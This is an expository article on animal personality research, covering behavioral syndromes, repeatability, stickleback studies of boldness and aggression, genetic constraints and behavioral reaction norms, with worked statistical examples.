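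It can't make up for a shortage of animals, however. Even if a researcher knew the true averages of 30 fish, and those averages correlated at 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the population correlation would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 300 fish, it would run from about 0.41 to 0.58. A researcher with 30 animals can therefore detect a strong syndrome but can't tell how strong it is, and uncertainty about each animal's average widens the interval further. Extra tests per animal are most useful when repeatability is low. Garamszegi and Herczeg suggest a pilot study that tests a few animals many times, to help researchers decide how to divide their effort between animals and repeats.

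### The individual gambit

Researchers have inferred most published syndromes from raw correlations, which requires assuming that the raw correlation is a good substitute for r_among. Behavioral ecologists call this assumption the "individual gambit", after the older "phenotypic gambit", which assumes that patterns in observable traits reflect the underlying genetics.

The dispute over the gambit began with Herczeg and Garamszegi's proposal for measuring how well each animal fits a syndrome. They suggested ranking the animals on two behaviors and calling the gap between an animal's two ranks its "syndrome deviation". The third-boldest fish would score zero if it was also the third most aggressive. Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012), in *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation'*, replied that raw correlations reflect both r_among and r_within, and that only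 r_among represents a syndrome. If the scores come from single tests, a fish may seem to deviate from the syndrome just because it was hungry during one of them.

Garamszegi and Herczeg accepted the distinction but doubted that behavioral ecologists could put it into practice. Besides the sample sizes, they worried about timing. An animal can't explore an arena and fight an intruder at once, so researchers have to test one behavior after the other. If the gap is short, stress from the first test may affect the second; if it is long, the animal's state may have changed, so the two departures no longer belong to the same occasion. They also pointed out that the formula assumes the same r_within for every individual, although hunger might link two behaviors strongly in one animal and weakly in another.

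The timing problem is serious for estimating r_within, but much less so for r_among. An animal's averages don't depend on testing both behaviors at once, and a long gap between the tests helps by keeping passing influences from affecting both scores. A short gap is more of a problem, since stress that carries over from one test to the next would create a correlation of its own. Garamszegi and Herczeg also argued that within-individual correlations may be biologically interesting, and that researchers shouldn't treat them only as a nuisance. That is a good reason to estimate them separately rather than rely on a raw correlation, which mixes them with correlations among individuals.

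Until better methods were available, they recommended checking that each behavior is repeatable and then correlating the animals' individual scores. This works best if r_within is close to zero. The raw correlation then has the right sign, although it understates the syndrome's strength. They cited their own meta-analysis as support, in which raw correlations were stronger when the behaviors were more repeatable. The formula predicts this pattern if r_among accounts for most of the raw correlation.

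Brommer and Class (2017), in *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, compared the raw correlation with r_among, using 109 pairs of estimates from 30 studies of 22 species. Contrary to their expectation, the raw correlation was on average a reasonable guide to both the sign and the size of r_among. They concluded that most syndromes in the literature are probably about as strong as reported, but warned that this doesn't justify using the raw correlation in any particular study.

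Their result supports the gambit, but for a different reason than its defenders had given. If departures were uncorrelated, raw correlations would be only about 40 percent as large as r_among at typical repeatabilities. For the two to be similar in size, r_within must usually be similar to r_among as well. Perhaps the same causes often work on both timescales. For example, good physical condition might make a fish bolder and more aggressive whether the condition lasts a week or a lifetime. Correlated measurement errors could also contribute. In either case, the gambit works because r_within usually resembles r_among, but the athletes and mice show that the two sometimes have opposite signs. The gambit is reasonable for summarizing a large literature, but a researcher making a claim about one population should test the animals repeatedly.

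### Stable traits without a stable syndrome

A syndrome can change even when individuals' traits persist. Wuerz and Krüger gave zebra finches five tests, twice at each of three life stages. They measured fearlessness by tonic immobility, a reflex in which an animal goes motionless as if a predator had caught it. The other tests measured aggression toward a mirror, activity in the home cage, boldness toward a new object and exploration of a new environment. The last round took place when the birds were just over a year old, and the study covered about 15 to 20 percent of a captive finch's life.

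| | About 2 months old | 3 to 4 months old | About 1 year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability of fearlessness | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Repeatability of exploration | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Repeatability of activity | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Repeatability of aggression | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Repeatability of boldness | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of activity and aggression | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
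| Correlation of activity and boldness | 0.35 | −0.56 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of boldness and aggression | 0.11 | −0.57 | 0.23 |

Fearlessness was repeatable at every stage, and its repeatability between the first and last rounds, almost a year apart, was 0.50. Exploration was repeatable within each stage, but not between the first and last rounds. Boldness was not reliably repeatable at any stage, possibly because Wuerz and Krüger used different objects in different rounds.

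Correlations between the traits were much less stable. At three to four months, the more active birds were also more aggressive and less willing to approach a new object. Wuerz and Krüger found no significant correlations at the other two stages, and by one year all three correlations among these traits had changed sign. Small samples probably don't explain this change, because the confidence intervals at three to four months and at one year don't overlap for any of the three pairs of traits. When Wuerz and Krüger analyzed the sexes separately, the correlations were somewhat stronger in females and absent in males.

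The repeatabilities also cast doubt on whether the young adults had a syndrome in the strict sense. The apparent syndrome didn't include fearlessness and exploration, the two traits with the best evidence of lasting differences, and the three traits it did include were among the least repeatable. Activity and boldness, for example, had repeatabilities of 0.19 and 0.16. Even if the scores were averages of both rounds and r_among were a perfect −1, the correlation among individuals could account for only about −0.30 of the −0.56 correlation between these traits. The rest would have to come from r_within. The repeatability estimates are rough, so this isn't conclusive, but much of the apparent syndrome may have reflected the birds' state when Wuerz and Krüger tested them. If so, it's not surprising that the syndrome was gone by the time the birds were a year old.

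### When two tests of one trait disagree

All of this assumes that researchers know which trait each test measures. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, argue that they often don't. They describe a study that gave guppies, a small tropical fish, three common tests of boldness: how they behaved in an open arena, how soon they emerged from a shelter, and how they reacted to a new object. Scores in the arena and emergence tests correlated with each other, but neither correlated with the reaction to the object. The researcher concluded that the new-object test shouldn't be used to measure boldness in guppies. In mountain chickadees, a North American songbird, exploration of a new object didn't correlate with exploration of a new environment.

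If two tests of boldness are uncorrelated, boldness may be specific to the context, as Coleman and Wilson concluded from their sunfish, or the tests may measure different traits and one of them has the wrong name. A positive correlation is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that two traits form a syndrome or that both tests measure a single trait. For example, among the 35 elephants that Hertel and colleagues studied, those that moved farther on average also spent less time in each place. Hertel and colleagues call this a syndrome, but an animal that covers more ground will usually leave each place sooner, so the two measures may largely describe one habit.

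Psychologists call it the "jingle fallacy" to assume that two traits are the same because they share a name, and the "jangle fallacy" to assume that one trait is two because it has two names. To avoid both, Carter and colleagues recommend giving the animals several tests and predicting in advance which scores should correlate and which shouldn't. If reactions to a new object measure exploration, they should correlate with exploration of an open arena but not with aggression toward other members of the species. If they measure boldness, Carter and colleagues suggest, they might correlate with aggression but not with exploration. That prediction depends on whether boldness and aggression are correlated in the species, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. Scores may also correlate because the tests use similar methods, so it helps to include tests that use different ones.

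Controls can also show that a trait has been misnamed. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to measure the boldness of sticklebacks by placing a predator in the next compartment. The fish behaved much the same when the compartment was empty, so the researchers renamed the trait "exploration of an altered environment".

Scores on two tests can also fail to correlate because neither test is very repeatable. If two tests measure exactly the same trait, each has a repeatability of 0.4, and animals' departures from their own averages are uncorrelated between the tests, the scores will correlate at only 0.4. A study that gave each test once to 30 animals would then fail to find a statistically significant correlation about four times in ten.

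## Boldness and aggression in sticklebacks: adaptation or constraint

In several species, the individuals that take more risks near predators also tend to be more aggressive toward their own kind. Behavioral ecologists have two main explanations for this syndrome. According to the constraint hypothesis, the same genes or hormones influence both behaviors, or individuals can't change their behavior enough to suit each context. A bold animal is then aggressive whether or not aggression helps it. According to the adaptive hypothesis, natural selection linked the behaviors because individuals with certain combinations did better than others.

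Biologists call selection for combinations of traits "correlational selection." Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020), in *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, give the example of garter snakes, in which the color pattern that best helps a snake survive an attack depends on how it reacts to the predator.

Under the constraint hypothesis, boldness and aggression share a mechanism that can't easily change, so they should be correlated in every population of a species, even when selection opposes the correlation. Under the adaptive hypothesis, selection produced the correlation, so it should appear only where the combination improves fitness. *The Quantitative Genetic Architecture of the Bold-Shy Continuum in Zebrafish, Danio rerio* adds that, under the adaptive hypothesis, the behaviors may no longer be correlated in a different environment.

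A single population in which boldness and aggression aren't correlated would refute the strictest form of the constraint hypothesis. But finding the correlation in every population wouldn't refute the adaptive hypothesis, since selection might favor the same combination everywhere.

Three-spined sticklebacks are well suited to this test because marine sticklebacks have repeatedly colonized lakes, ponds and rivers, only some of which contain predatory fish. Researchers can therefore compare populations of one species that have lived with very different risks of predation.

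### From one population to twelve

In the original example, from 1976, Felicity Huntingford tested sticklebacks with rivals of their own species and with a pike. The fish that were more aggressive toward rivals also tended to be bolder toward the pike. Rivals and pike call for different responses, so the correlation suggested a shared cause. The experiments couldn't show whether that cause was a fixed link between the traits or selection favoring the combination in those particular fish.

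Bell and Judy Stamps (2004), in *Development of behavioural differences between individuals and populations of sticklebacks*, followed fish from two Californian populations as they grew up. According to Smith and Blumstein's (2012) summary, in a population that had evolved under strong predation, individuals' behavior fluctuated during development but the correlations between behaviors remained stable. Wuerz and Krüger found almost the reverse in zebra finches, where some traits lasted and the correlations changed sign. These sticklebacks' behaviors changed together, as they would if one mechanism controlled them all.

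Such a mechanism might be a feature of the species or only of that population. Bell's 2005 comparison of two Californian populations suggested that it was specific to the population, because the behaviors were more strongly correlated where there was more predation. But populations can also differ in food, temperature and ancestry, any of which might explain the difference in correlation.

Niels Dingemanse and colleagues (2007) therefore compared twelve Welsh populations, six with predatory fish and six without, in *Behavioural syndromes differ predictably between 12 populations of stickleback*. They tested young fish for aggression toward their own species, general activity, and exploration of new food, new surroundings and altered surroundings. They treated each population, rather than each fish, as one data point, because fish from the same pond aren't independent tests of the hypothesis.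 Aggression, activity and exploration were correlated in the populations that lived with predators, but only weakly or not at all in the others.

This is the best evidence from wild sticklebacks that the syndrome depends on the environment, but the populations also differed in the size of their habitat. Those with predators lived in large bodies of water, and those without lived in small ponds. Of two populations that Dingemanse later used for breeding, one lived in a reservoir of about 3 square kilometers and the other in a pond of 214 square meters, some 14,000 times smaller. Anything that varies with the size of a pond, such as crowding or the kind of food available, could also have affected the correlations.

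These were also raw correlations, so the ones from ponds without predators might be weaker only because behavior there was less repeatable.

### An experiment with trout

In *Exposure to predation generates personality in threespined sticklebacks*, Bell and Sih (2007) tested whether predators could create a syndrome. They measured the boldness and aggression of sticklebacks, exposed them to trout that could eat them, and measured the survivors again. The two behaviors were correlated only after the exposure.

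Predators can produce this result in two ways. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 fish, 25 of each type in the table, so boldness and aggression are unrelated. Trout then eat 5 of the 25 fish in each matching group (bold and aggressive, or shy and peaceful) and 15 of the 25 in each mixed group.

| | Before the trout | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and aggressive | 25 | 20 |
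| Bold and peaceful | 25 | 10 |
| Shy and aggressive | 25 | 10 |
| Shy and peaceful | 25 | 20 |
| Correlation of boldness and aggression | 0 | 0.33 |

The correlation here comes entirely from which fish died, because no fish changed its behavior. A researcher who had tested all the fish beforehand would find the same correlation of 0.33 in the survivors' earlier scores.

The other possibility is plasticity, in which individual fish change their behavior. If five fish rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in boldness and 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5 in aggression, the rank correlation is 0.6. If the second and fourth fish swap aggression ranks after meeting a predator, the correlation rises to 1 without any fish dying.

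Bell and Sih could separate selection from plasticity because they had tested the same fish before and after exposure, and they concluded that both had contributed. Dingemanse and colleagues add that the average fish in this experiment became less aggressive after exposure but no less bold. They also say that the fish largely kept their rank order in boldness but not in aggression, as in the example of the five fish.

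The experiment is strong evidence against a fixed link between boldness and aggression, since the two were initially uncorrelated in these fish and aggression could change without a change in boldness. It is weaker evidence that the syndrome had evolved in the wild populations. Selection within one generation changes the next only to the extent that offspring inherit the selected traits, and offspring don't automatically inherit plastic changes in the survivors' behavior.

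Experiments with other species have had different results. In guppies, Smith and Blumstein found that a syndrome disappeared after the fish experienced a predator-like stimulus. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (2026) reports that growing up with predation risk strongly affected how much the behavior of poison frog tadpoles varied, both among and within individuals, but left the correlations between behaviors largely unchanged. Predators therefore don't strengthen syndromes in every species, and the stickleback result needs an explanation specific to sticklebacks or to how they encounter predators.

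### Are the correlations genetic?

To find out whether the differences between populations are inherited, researchers have to breed fish from each population and raise the offspring in the same conditions. They can then estimate the genetic correlation between two behaviors, which is the correlation between the inherited contributions to each. For example, if the siblings of bold fish tend to be sociable even when raised in separate tanks, some of the same genes probably influence boldness and sociability.

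The raw correlation combines the genetic correlation with everything else:

r_P = r_G × √(h1² × h2²) + r_R × √((1 − h1²) × (1 − h2²))

Here r_P is the raw correlation, r_G is the genetic correlation, and r_R is the residual correlation, which covers the remaining influences. h1² and h2² are the two behaviors' heritabilities, the shares of their variance due to genetic differences that parents pass on predictably. The formula has the same form as the one that splits a raw correlation into among-individual and within-individual parts, but it divides the variation differently. For example, a lasting effect of upbringing is part of r_R here, but part of r_among in the other formula.

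Dingemanse and colleagues analyzed 84 families of sticklebacks bred from two of the Welsh populations, those in the large reservoir with predators and the small pond without. They split each clutch of eggs and, after hatching, divided the young between tanks with low and high perceived risk. In the high-risk tanks, the fish saw a live perch for half an hour every other day between the ages of 29 and 49 days. They also encountered water that had held perch, and a model perch chased them for two minutes every four days. The low-risk fish got a stone, ordinary water and a metal rod with no model, so they experienced much the same disturbance without the signs of a predator.

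The researchers then tested 1,041 fish at about seven weeks old. They filmed each fish in a new tank for five minutes. The next morning they measured how readily it approached another stickleback, and two hours later they recorded how it behaved toward a live perch behind a barrier. They expected families to differ in how they responded to risk, and these differences to strengthen the genetic correlations between behaviors in the high-risk tanks.

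Families differed in their responses, but the genetic correlations were no stronger under high risk. In both populations, genes that made fish more exploratory also tended to make them more sociable and bolder toward the perch. These correlations were stronger within each level of risk than between the two levels, so partly different genes influenced behavior in safe and dangerous tanks. The researchers fitted five possible arrangements of the correlations to 1,000 plausible sets of estimates. The arrangement with stronger correlations within each level of risk fitted best in 73 percent of the sets for one population and 71 percent for the other. A single syndrome covering both levels came next, with 18 and 19 percent.

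Residual correlations and heritabilities didn't differ much between treatments either, so the experiment did not reproduce the tighter correlations found in wild fish living with predators. Dingemanse and colleagues concluded that the difference in the wild must come from conditions missing from the laboratory. Some wild fish might feed in safe places with little food, while others join shoals that take risks to find more. Each way of life would require its own set of behaviors, which would strengthen the residual correlation.

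For these behaviors, √(h1² × h2²) was typically between 0.32 and 0.39. At 0.35, the raw correlation is roughly 0.35 × r_G + 0.65 × r_R, so a change in the residual correlation has almost twice the effect of an equal change in the genetic correlation. Two populations could therefore have very different raw correlations without differing genetically.

Dingemanse and colleagues also suggest that predators might kill fish whose poor combinations of behaviors come from experience rather than genes. The surviving parents would then show a correlation that their laboratory-bred offspring would not. This would reconcile the breeding experiment with the selection that Bell and Sih observed, but nobody has tested it in these populations.

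The breeding experiment did not measure aggression, so it tested a related syndrome rather than the one Huntingford found. Its estimates of individual genetic correlations were imprecise, so it could have missed a moderate effect of risk. It also compared only one population with predators and one without, which can't establish whether the two types of population generally differ.

Other analyses of Welsh sticklebacks suggest that their genetics differs between populations. In *Individual experience and evolutionary history of predation affect expression of heritable variation*, Dingemanse, Van Der Plas and colleagues (2009) had already used the same breeding experiment to show that both a population's history and a fish's own experience of predators influence heritable variation. In *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues measured how much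 more than 1,000 fish of known parentage each explored at first, and how much this changed over the next few hours. The genetic correlation between the two measures was positive in some populations and negative in others, and the raw correlation did not predict it well.

### What the sticklebacks settle

The stickleback studies show that boldness and aggression don't always go together in this species. Some populations have little or no correlation between the two, and Bell and Sih's fish showed one only after exposure to trout. Measurement error could explain a missing correlation in a single pond, but it's unlikely to explain both Bell and Sih's result and a pattern across twelve populations.

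The studies don't establish that selection favored the combination. That would require evidence that bold, aggressive fish and shy, peaceful fish leave more offspring than mixed types where predators are present, but not elsewhere. The twelve-population study shows a pattern that this kind of selection would produce, and the trout experiment shows selection within a generation, but the breeding experiment did not find the expected genetic difference. If living with predators is enough to create the correlation in each new generation, populations with and without predators may differ in the syndrome without having evolved different genes for it. The capacity to develop the syndrome could itself be an adaptation, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

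The similar genetic correlations in the two laboratory-bred populations are consistent with constraint, but they may instead reflect the short history of the pond without predators. It was built only around 1980, and the researchers caught its fish in 2006. The founders may have brought their genetic correlations from waters with predators, and the population may not have had time to lose them.

The kind of predator also matters. In *Predator hunting modes induce varied selection pressures on prey personality*, McKee, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior of 98 cotton rats in the Florida Everglades and then fitted them with radio collars. Birds and mammals, which hunt actively, were more likely to kill the shyer and more active rats, while snakes, which mostly wait in ambush, seemed more likely to kill the less active ones. Grouping sticklebacks only by whether they live with predators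 may therefore also be too coarse.

Average behavior can evolve. *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks* reports that laboratory-reared sticklebacks of marine and freshwater descent differed in average sociability, aggressiveness and activity. In nine-spined sticklebacks, a related species, laboratory-reared fish from ponds without predatory fish were both bolder and more aggressive than marine fish, although there was little sign of a syndrome within the populations. Two behaviors can evidently evolve in the same direction because selection favors each, even if the two are not linked in individuals.

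### Limited plasticity and spillover

Shared genes are only one possible constraint. Even an animal that could produce any behavior might not know which one to produce. Suppose trout are present on 10 days in 100, and a fish has a cue that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not there are trout. If it follows the cue, it will miss the trout on 2 days and hide unnecessarily on 18. If it ignores the cue and always feeds in the open, it will be wrong on only 10 days. Following the cue is better only if missing the trout does more than 2.25 times as much harm as hiding unnecessarily. A more accurate cue would help, but the fish might have to spend time near the trout to get one.

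Switching also has disadvantages. A fish that takes several hours to calm down after a trout leaves loses feeding time, but one that relaxes quickly may be caught when the trout returns. Where conditions change faster than fish can adjust, a fish with a fixed level of boldness may do better than one that constantly switches.

These costs can explain why a fish is consistently bold, but not why it is also aggressive. Explaining that requires what behavioral ecologists call spillover, in which a tendency carries over from one context to another. The standard example is female fishing spiders, whose voracity toward prey may extend to the males that court them.

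If this is right, females that attack prey more readily should also attack more males. Johnson and Sih (2005) found that attacks on males before mating correlated with voracity and boldness in the fishing spider *Dolomedes triton*. But Simona Kralj-Fišer and colleagues (2016), in *Mate choice and sexual size dimorphism, not personality*, concluded that spillover did not explain cannibalism in raft spiders, which belong to the same genus. They attributed the attacks to females' choice among males and to the size difference between the sexes.

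A female that kills a small or unattractive male may lose little if better ones are available, and she gains a meal. Hunger is another possible explanation, since a hungry female may attack both prey and males. To separate hunger from spillover, researchers would have to test each female with prey several times, at controlled levels of hunger. Spillover may still explain females that kill every male and never reproduce, because mate choice explains them poorly, but it isn't a safe explanation for sexual cannibalism in general.

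Limits on plasticity can also lead to adaptation. An animal that can't be equally good at everything may do best to specialize, and selection will then favor other traits that suit its specialty. For example, if some sticklebacks are poor at switching between defending a territory and following a shoal, selection could favor aggression in those that stay and sociability in those that roam, producing a behavioral syndrome.

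### How much genetic correlations slow evolution

A genetic correlation affects evolution because selection on one trait changes the other. Over one generation, the changes in the population's average boldness and aggression are

change in boldness = V1 × s1 + C × s2

change in aggression = C × s1 + V2 × s2

V1 and V2 are the genetic variances of boldness and aggression, and C is the genetic covariance between them. s1 and s2 measure how strongly selection acts directly on each behavior, and a negative value means selection favors less of it. If both variances are 1, C equals the genetic correlation. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.6.

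| Selection on boldness, on aggression | Change in boldness | Change in aggression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, −0.1 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

In the first row, aggression increases although selection doesn't favor it, which biologists call a correlated response to selection. In the other rows, the population evolves four times as fast when selection favors more of both behaviors as when it favors more boldness and less aggression. The correlation slows evolution in one direction and speeds it up in another. With two behaviors, it blocks evolution completely only if it is exactly 1 or −1.

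Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, used published genetic variances and covariances to estimate the size of this effect, which they measured as average autonomy. Autonomy is the share of the evolutionary response in a given direction that would remain if the population couldn't change in any other direction. For example, if boldness and aggression have a genetic correlation of 0.6, boldness can evolve only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 times as fast when aggression has to stay the same. Average autonomy is the mean over all possible directions of selection. In this example it is 0.80, which is higher than 0.64 because the correlation doesn't hinder selection for more of both behaviors.

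In one analysis, behavioral syndromes reduced the potential for independent evolution by 33 percent on average, compared with 13 to 18 percent for correlations among life-history traits or among traits of body form. For two behaviors with equal genetic variances, a 33 percent loss would require a genetic correlation of about 0.74. This suggests that syndromes constrain evolution substantially but not completely. However, the estimate assumes that selection acts equally in every direction, which it doesn't in real environments.

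Brommer (2014), in *Using average autonomy to test whether behavioral syndromes constrain evolution*, questioned how to interpret average autonomy. Unequal variances also lower it. If two behaviors are uncorrelated but one has four times the genetic variance of the other, average autonomy is also 0.80. Selection for equal increases in both would mostly change the more variable one, even though no syndrome links them. Imprecise data can lower average autonomy too, because errors that make a correlation look strongly positive or strongly negative both reduce it. The 33 percent figure is therefore better treated as a rough indication than as a measurement of the effect of syndromes alone.

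### How an adaptation can become a constraint

If genetic correlations have guided evolution, related populations should have similar correlations, and their average behavior should have diverged mostly in the directions that those correlations make easy. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, tested both predictions in a field cricket, *Gryllus integer*. The populations came from different environments and differed in average behavior, but had much the same genetic correlations. Their averages had also diverged mainly in the directions set by the shared syndrome.

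This is stronger evidence for constraint than a raw correlation that recurs in several populations, because it links inherited variation to how the populations diverged. Royauté and colleagues argued that shared genes and cellular mechanisms explain the pattern better than selection for particular combinations of behaviors. Selection could still have produced a similar pattern if it had favored the same combinations throughout the species' range, and a comparison of living populations can't entirely rule that out.

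In another cricket, *Teleogryllus emma*, activity and aggression are correlated in males but not in females, according to *Activity‐aggression behavioural syndromes exist in males but not in females*. The sexes share most of their genes, so this looks like evidence against constraint, though females may just have little reason to fight. If they rarely do, their aggression can't show much of a correlation with activity.

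Crickets and sticklebacks may differ in how firmly their behaviors are linked, but the adaptation and constraint hypotheses also explain partly different things. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2013) point out that traits are often correlated because the same genetic, hormonal or cognitive mechanisms affect several of them, and that explaining how the correlations evolved requires studying both the mechanisms and their benefits. For example, a hormone that raises both boldness and aggression explains how a fish comes to have both, while selection may explain why the fish's hormone system works this way.

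How long a correlation lasts after selection stops favoring it depends on its genetic cause. If selection has only brought together separate genes that sit far apart in the genome, random mating will halve the association each generation, leaving about 3 percent after five. But if selection has favored gene variants that each affect both behaviors, reshuffling the genes can't separate the effects. The two behaviors can then evolve independently only slowly, unless other variants appear that change one behavior alone.

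Suppose that the presence of trout in a lake has favored boldness and aggression in combination for many generations, and that genetic variants affecting both behaviors have produced a genetic correlation of 0.6 between them. The trout then disappear, and selection begins to favor bold fish that spend less time fighting. At the rates in the last row of the table, the population would need 25 generations to raise boldness by one unit and lower aggression by one unit, compared with 10 if the behaviors were genetically independent. If the trout returned and selection again favored more of both behaviors, the population could raise each by one unit in about 6 generations.

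## Behavioral reaction norms: average behavior and response to context together

Differences between animals can persist while every animal changes its behavior, as in the example of the three steady fish. An animal with a personality can therefore also be flexible, although *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* states that "individuals expressing high consistency cannot be flexible".

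Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural reaction norms*, resolved the conflict by treating an animal's average behavior and its responsiveness as complementary aspects of the same individual. In their framework, a line describes each animal better than a single number does. This line, the animal's behavioral reaction norm, gives its expected behavior in each context. The line's height gives the animal's average behavior, such as how bold it is, and the slope gives how much its behavior changes with context. A bold fish may have a steep line or a flat one, so researchers have to measure both height and slope.

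### The model

The model adds a slope to the basic repeatability model:

y_ij = (μ + a_i) + (β + b_i) × x_ij + e_ij

As before, y_ij is the score of individual i in test j. x_ij measures the context of that test, such as the water temperature. μ is the population's average behavior when x is zero, and a_i is individual i's difference from that average. β is the population slope, the average change in behavior when x rises by one unit, and b_i is the difference between individual i's slope and β. e_ij is the difference between the score and the individual's own line.

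The intercept, μ + a_i, represents the animal's behavioral type, and the slope, β + b_i, represents its plasticity. The less the animal's scores vary around the line, the more predictable it is.

Suppose researchers time how long fish stay in the open, and code tests without the smell of a predator as −1 and tests with it as +1. If μ is 10 minutes and β is −2, the average fish spends 12 minutes in the open without the smell and 8 with it. Fish A has an intercept of 12 and a slope of −1, so its expected times are 13 and 11 minutes. Fish B has an intercept of 10 and a slope of −3, so its expected times are 13 and 7 minutes. The two fish behave alike without the smell, but A is much bolder when the smell is present.

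If all the fish had the same slope, their lines would be parallel, with the same gaps between them in every context. If the bolder fish also had higher slopes, the lines would fan out as x increased, so the gaps would widen but the order could stay the same. If slopes varied independently of boldness, many lines would cross, and the boldest fish in one context might be among the shyest in another. Hertel and colleagues describe a study of perch in which the fish swam more in warmer water but differed in how much more, so individual differences were larger at higher temperatures.

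Biologists call a difference in slopes an individual-by-environment interaction (here, an individual-by-context interaction), meaning that the effect of the context depends on the individual.

### Repeatable in each context, but different between them

Let V_a be the variance of the intercepts, V_b the variance of the slopes, and C the covariance between them. Mitchell and Houslay (2020), in *Context-dependent trait covariances*, give the formulas that link these to behavior in particular contexts:

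among-individual variance in context x = V_a + 2C × x + V_b × x²

covariance between contexts x1 and x2 = V_a + C × (x1 + x2) + V_b × x1 × x2

μ and β don't appear because they are the same for every individual and so can't make individuals differ.

Suppose V_a is 2, V_b is 1, C is 0 and the residual variance is 4. The among-individual variance in each context is 2 + 1 = 3, because x² is 1 at both x = −1 and x = +1. Repeatability is therefore 3/7, or 0.43, both with the smell and without it, which is slightly above the average for animal behavior. But the covariance between the contexts is 2 − 1 = 1, so individuals' expected values in the two contexts correlate at only 1/3, or 0.33. If two of these fish are picked at random, the one that is bolder without the smell will also be bolder with it about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scores from one test in each context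 would correlate even more weakly, at 1/7, or 0.14.

The table compares this population with three others. The residual variance is 4 in all of them.

| Lines | V_a | V_b | C | R at −1 | R at +1 | Correlation between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Crossing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Reversing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1 |
| Fanning | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1 |

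The first three populations have the same R, so a researcher who measured repeatability separately in each context couldn't tell them apart. Yet the correlation between individuals' boldness in the two contexts is 1 in the parallel population and −1 in the reversing one. In the fanning population, individuals keep the same order in both contexts, but they differ so little in one of them that a test there would show almost no personality.

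Combining the tests from both contexts doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher tested the crossing population many times in each context, and used a model that removed the average effect of the smell but gave every fish the same slope, the differences in slope would end up in the residual variance. R would then be about 2/7, or 0.29, which is lower than the repeatability within either context. The researcher couldn't tell from R alone whether the fish were erratic or differed in how they responded to the smell.

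In real animals, the correlation between contexts can be well below 1. Mitchell and Houslay describe an experiment that exposed guppies to simulated predation risk. Some movement behaviors correlated at only 0.42 between safe and risky conditions, so a guppy's rank on these behaviors in safe conditions was a fairly poor guide to its rank under risk.

A second way to analyze such data is to treat behavior in each context as a separate trait and estimate the correlation between the traits. Biologists call this a character state model. If individuals don't differ in plasticity, the correlation will be 1 and the among-individual variance will be the same in every context. For two contexts, this model is mathematically equivalent to a reaction norm. With more contexts, a straight reaction norm needs fewer estimates, but it requires contexts that fall along a scale, as temperatures do. The character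 state model also works for contexts with no natural order, such as different kinds of prompt for a language model.

### Syndromes that depend on the context

When individuals differ in their slopes, correlations between behaviors can also change with the context. Suppose boldness and aggression each have the variances of the crossing population, and their intercepts have a covariance of 1. Suppose also that the slope of each behavior has a covariance of −0.5 with the intercept of the other, and that the two slopes are uncorrelated. The covariance between boldness and aggression is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 without the smell and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with it. Since the variances are 3, r_among is 0.67 without the smell and zero with it. Researchers who tested the fish in only one context would find a strong syndrome or none, depending on which context they used.

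Mitchell and Houslay cite a study of blue tits in which docility and handling stress formed a syndrome in nestlings but not in adults. In the guppies, however, the correlations between movement behaviors stayed much the same under risk, even though individuals' rankings changed. A syndrome can therefore persist while individuals change position within it.

### Does a bold animal change less?

Many researchers want to know whether personality and plasticity are correlated, for example whether bold animals respond less to their surroundings. The model's measure of this relationship is the correlation between intercepts and slopes, but its value depends on which context the researcher codes as zero.

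The correlation between intercept and slope depends on how the researcher codes the contexts, even though the fish and their lines stay the same. In the crossing population, it is zero with codes of −1 and +1. If the codes are 0 and 2, the intercept becomes the fish's expected behavior without the smell. Its variance is 3, and its covariance with the slope is −1, so the correlation is −1/√3, or −0.58. With codes of −2 and 0, the correlation is +0.58.

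Researchers often set zero at the average context, so that the intercept is the animal's overall average. Mitchell and Houslay point out that this may not be the most meaningful choice. A new object is only new in the first test, so a study of boldness might do better to set zero there. Either choice is legitimate, but a correlation between "personality" and "plasticity" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows where zero was set.

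A recent experiment shows that the correlation can easily mislead. In *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, Singh and Bhat (2026) kept zebrafish in clear or cloudy water for a month, then tested each fish repeatedly in both. The repeatability of boldness across the two kinds of test water was 0.75 (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.88) among fish kept in clear water and 0.36 (0 to 0.57) among those kept in cloudy water. They concluded that a month in cloudy water had made the fish more flexible.

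In the fish kept in clear water, the correlation between intercepts and slopes was −0.68 for both activity and aggression and −0.87 for boldness. Singh and Bhat took this to mean that fish with higher scores adjusted less. But clear water was the reference condition for their estimates of average behavior. If it was also the zero point for each fish's line, the intercept was the fish's level in clear water, and a negative correlation could appear even if the fish's overall average was unrelated to its response.

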